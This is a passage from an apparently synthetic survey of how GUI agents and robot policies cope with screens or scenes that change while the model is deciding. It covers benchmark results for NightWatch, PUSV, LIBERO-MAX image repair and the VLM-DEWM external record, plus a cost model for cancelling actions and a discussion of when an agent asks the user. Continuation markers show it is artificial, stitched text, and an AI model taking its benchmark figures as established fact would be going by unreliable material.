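| NightWatch | 44.2% ± 5.1 | 34.7% ± 4.1 |

With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, NightWatch raised the success rate by 4.7 points, or seven more successful runs out of 147. Run-to-run deviations were 4 to 5 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance. The agent solved the same number of tasks at least once, 26 of 49, with or without NightWatch. With Qwen3.8-27B, NightWatch did not change the success rate.

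These figures are uncertain. Su and colleagues also rebuilt the ordinary agent's fixed two-second wait inside their own program and tested it in separate runs. This version scored 33.3%, 6.2 points below the ordinary agent in the table, although both use the same waiting rule. That difference is larger than NightWatch's gain.

The clicks themselves provide stronger evidence for voiding actions. Without void, the target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions, compared with 3.6% for the full system. Success fell from 44.2% with the full system to 36.1% without void, 38.1% without wake and 30.6% without interrupt. Scores vary so much between runs that the order of the last three figures means little.

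PUSV did worse than the ordinary agent with both models. On live dashboards, MiMo-V2.6-Flash succeeded in 70.4% of runs without a check, 51.9% with PUSV and 81.5% with NightWatch. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. Dashboards refresh constantly, so PUSV kept rejecting good clicks.

NightWatch's developers ran all of these comparisons. They switched off AOI's list of page elements so that every method received only screenshots, and they left out PUSV's window test, which has no use inside a single browser page. Both choices are reasonable, but AOI and PUSV might score higher if their own developers tested them.

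### When the screen changes faster than the model

The ordinary agent and NightWatch both failed 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks in every run. On these tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Flash reasoned for an average of 9.1 seconds per step, and the message or game piece it needed often changed in less time.

Interrupting the model or voiding its actions doesn't help when the screen changes faster than the model can respond. If the screen changes every three seconds and the model needs nine, every screenshot is out of date before the model has finished with it, and restarting only gives it another screenshot with the same problem. NightWatch allows at most two interruptions and two voided actions per step, so the agent eventually acts. But only a faster model or a plan prepared in advance fixes the underlying problem.

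The watcher's 16 questions also don't cover whether the agent's reason for acting still holds. The void questions cover the target area and new dialogs, so if a ticket price changed elsewhere on the page, the watcher would probably not stop the purchase. NightWatch is therefore better suited to catching moved buttons and unexpected windows than the price changes that every agent in DynWeb failed to handle.

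### Repairing a robot's camera images

A robot arm can also check its images before using them. The frozen-image test in LIBERO-Pro2.0 did not show how a robot could detect a faulty image. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple solution for sensor noise and blacked-out patches.

Before X-VLA receives an image, a program estimates the image's noise and looks for black rectangles. If the noise or the black area exceeds a limit, the program fills in the rectangles from the surrounding pixels and smooths the noise. It needs no training, no clean image for comparison and no signal that the image has been corrupted. The researchers tested it on 300 pairs of runs.

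| Processing | Success without the event | Success with sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Repair only faulty images | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Repair every image | 68.3% | 47.3% |

Repairing faulty images raised the success rate under sensor noise by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.3. Thirty-three runs succeeded only with repair, and 12 only without it. Even with repair, the success rate was 19.3 points lower than in runs without the noise. Missed detections can't explain this gap, because the program flagged every new image the policy received after the noise began. The repaired images were presumably still harder to use than clean ones.

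False alarms did almost no harm here. Even when the program processed every image, the success rate in runs without the event did not fall. A needless repair changes an image only slightly, which is less disruptive than needlessly cancelling a whole decision. Inspecting the images took about 9 milliseconds, and inspecting and repairing them took about 49.

The result covers one policy and one type of event. The program also looks for the same kinds of damage that the benchmark adds, so it may work less well with a dirty lens or strong glare. It can't help when someone moves the cup, because the image is undamaged.

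### An external record for factory robots

A robot that works at several stations also needs to know about things its cameras no longer show. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information in a database outside the vision-language model that plans the robot's work. The database stores where each object is, how objects relate to one another, how far the task has progressed and what the robot is doing, such as holding a part.

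Before each subtask, the model has to write down its proposed action, the assumed state of the scene, and the expected result. A program checks the proposal against the database and blocks the action if it is physically impossible. After the action, the program compares the actual result with the expected one. If they differ, it tries to find the cause, so that the robot can correct that problem instead of blindly repeating the action or replanning the whole task.

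For example, the database lists one part at a station, but the cameras show two when the robot arrives because someone has restocked the shelf. A planner that relies on its earlier notes may pick up the wrong part or fail to recognize when it has finished. If an external record holds the number of parts, the program can update it before the model makes its next decision.

The record also changes with each action. When the robot picks up a part, the program deletes the entry that places the part on the shelf and records that the robot is holding it. If a sensor shows that the part has slipped from the gripper, the program restores the earlier entries. The restored record lists the part as on the shelf, but the part may be on the floor, so the robot still has to look for it.

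Tang and colleagues compared the system with other planners that had a memory. They report that it raised the accuracy of tracking the state of the scene from 56% to 93% when a robot explored a large facility. It recovered from 95% of the failures they deliberately caused, while the other planners recovered from fewer than 5%. It also reduced the vision-language model's computing by more than 70%. These gains are large, but the system's developers reported them. The system also differs from the other planners in having a better memory, a check before each action and a diagnosis afterwards, and the results do not show how much each contributes.

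Tang and colleagues illustrate the value of early correction with a calculation. If each step fails 5% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a 50-step task succeeds in about 8% of attempts (0.95⁵⁰). If a check caught and repaired four in five of those failures, 1% of steps would still fail, and about 61% of attempts would succeed.

### False alarms and missed changes

A missed change means that the agent carries out a wrong action. A false alarm means that it discards a good one and has to decide again. Let p be the probability that the pending action is no longer valid, H the harm it would do in that case, and R the cost of deciding again. Going ahead has an expected cost of pH, and cancelling costs R, so the program should cancel if

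p > R/H

Suppose deciding again takes 10 seconds. If a wrong click opens an advertisement and the agent needs 20 seconds to get back, the program should cancel only if p, the probability that the click is wrong, is above 50%. If a wrong click would make the user overpay for a ticket by $100, and the user values the 10 seconds at 10 cents, the program should cancel if p is above 0.1%.

NightWatch uses the same 80% limit before every action. If the watcher's probabilities are accurate, that limit is right only when a wrong action is 1.25 times as bad as deciding again. The limit may be reasonable in a game, but it is far too high for a payment. A better design would lower it for actions that the agent can't undo.

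A check's usefulness also depends on how often targets change, so one that helps on a busy page could be mostly a nuisance on a quiet desktop. On OSWorld, the target changed before 1.2% of the ordinary agent's targeted actions. A hypothetical check that catches every changed target but also rejects 5% of good clicks would raise 12 justified alarms and 49 false ones per 1,000 clicks there. On DynaCU-Bench, where the figure was 15.9% without void, the same check would raise 159 justified alarms and 42 false ones.

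False alarms can also repeat. If harmless changes occur at random at a rate of λ per second and the agent takes Δ seconds to decide, a check that rejects an action after any change will let it through with probability exp(−λΔ). The agent then needs exp(λΔ) attempts on average. For a decision time of 6.5 seconds, that is about two attempts if a harmless change occurs every ten seconds on average. If one occurs every two seconds, the agent needs about 26 attempts and makes almost no progress.

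Another drawback of cancelling a robot arm's planned movements is that the replacements may be worse, as they were for X-VLA in *CALVIN-MAX*. Zhang and colleagues propose that a robot should compare each new observation with what it expected, and then continue, cancel the remaining movements or stop, depending on whether the difference matters for the task. They have not tested this. A test should also include runs in which nothing changes, to measure the harm from unnecessary interruptions.

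### When to ask the user or stop

Looking again is enough when the agent can tell from the new observation what to do. If a banner has pushed the Continue button down, the agent can click the button in its new place, and an alert would only disturb the user. If a ticket has gone from $500 to $550 and the user has set a limit of $600, the agent can likewise buy it without an alert.

Asking the user makes more sense than looking again when the change raises a question that the instruction does not answer. The cheap ticket may have sold out, with a similar one available for a departure two hours later, or another person may have filled in the spreadsheet cell that the agent was about to edit. Looking again would not tell the agent what the user wants. The agent should also ask only when a wrong guess would do enough harm to justify the interruption. Jiang and colleagues' monitor alerts the user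 after every recorded change, which risks teaching people to dismiss the alerts without reading them.

If the agent can't undo an action and its observations go out of date before it can act, it should stop. An agent that needs ten seconds to decide shouldn't bid in an auction where the price changes every three, however often it looks. It could bid safely if the website accepted a condition with the bid, such as "bid only if the price is still below $600", and then checked the price and placed the bid in one step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers offer something similar, by carrying out a click only if the relevant part of the page still matches the agent's description. They also suggest letting the agent briefly freeze a small part of the page. Either would prevent errors caused by changes between the agent's check and its click.

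An agent can also act first and then have a language model judge the result. This can catch mistakes that a check before the click missed, but it requires another observation and another model call at every step, and the judge can be wrong. It is useful only if the agent can still reverse the action, so it is better suited to following a link than to making a payment.

A robot should usually stop when a person's hand enters its path, because a collision is far worse than a delay. But a robot pouring coffee or holding a part above a table can't just freeze or let go. It needs a safe way to stop for each stage of the task, such as tilting the container upright or setting the part down.
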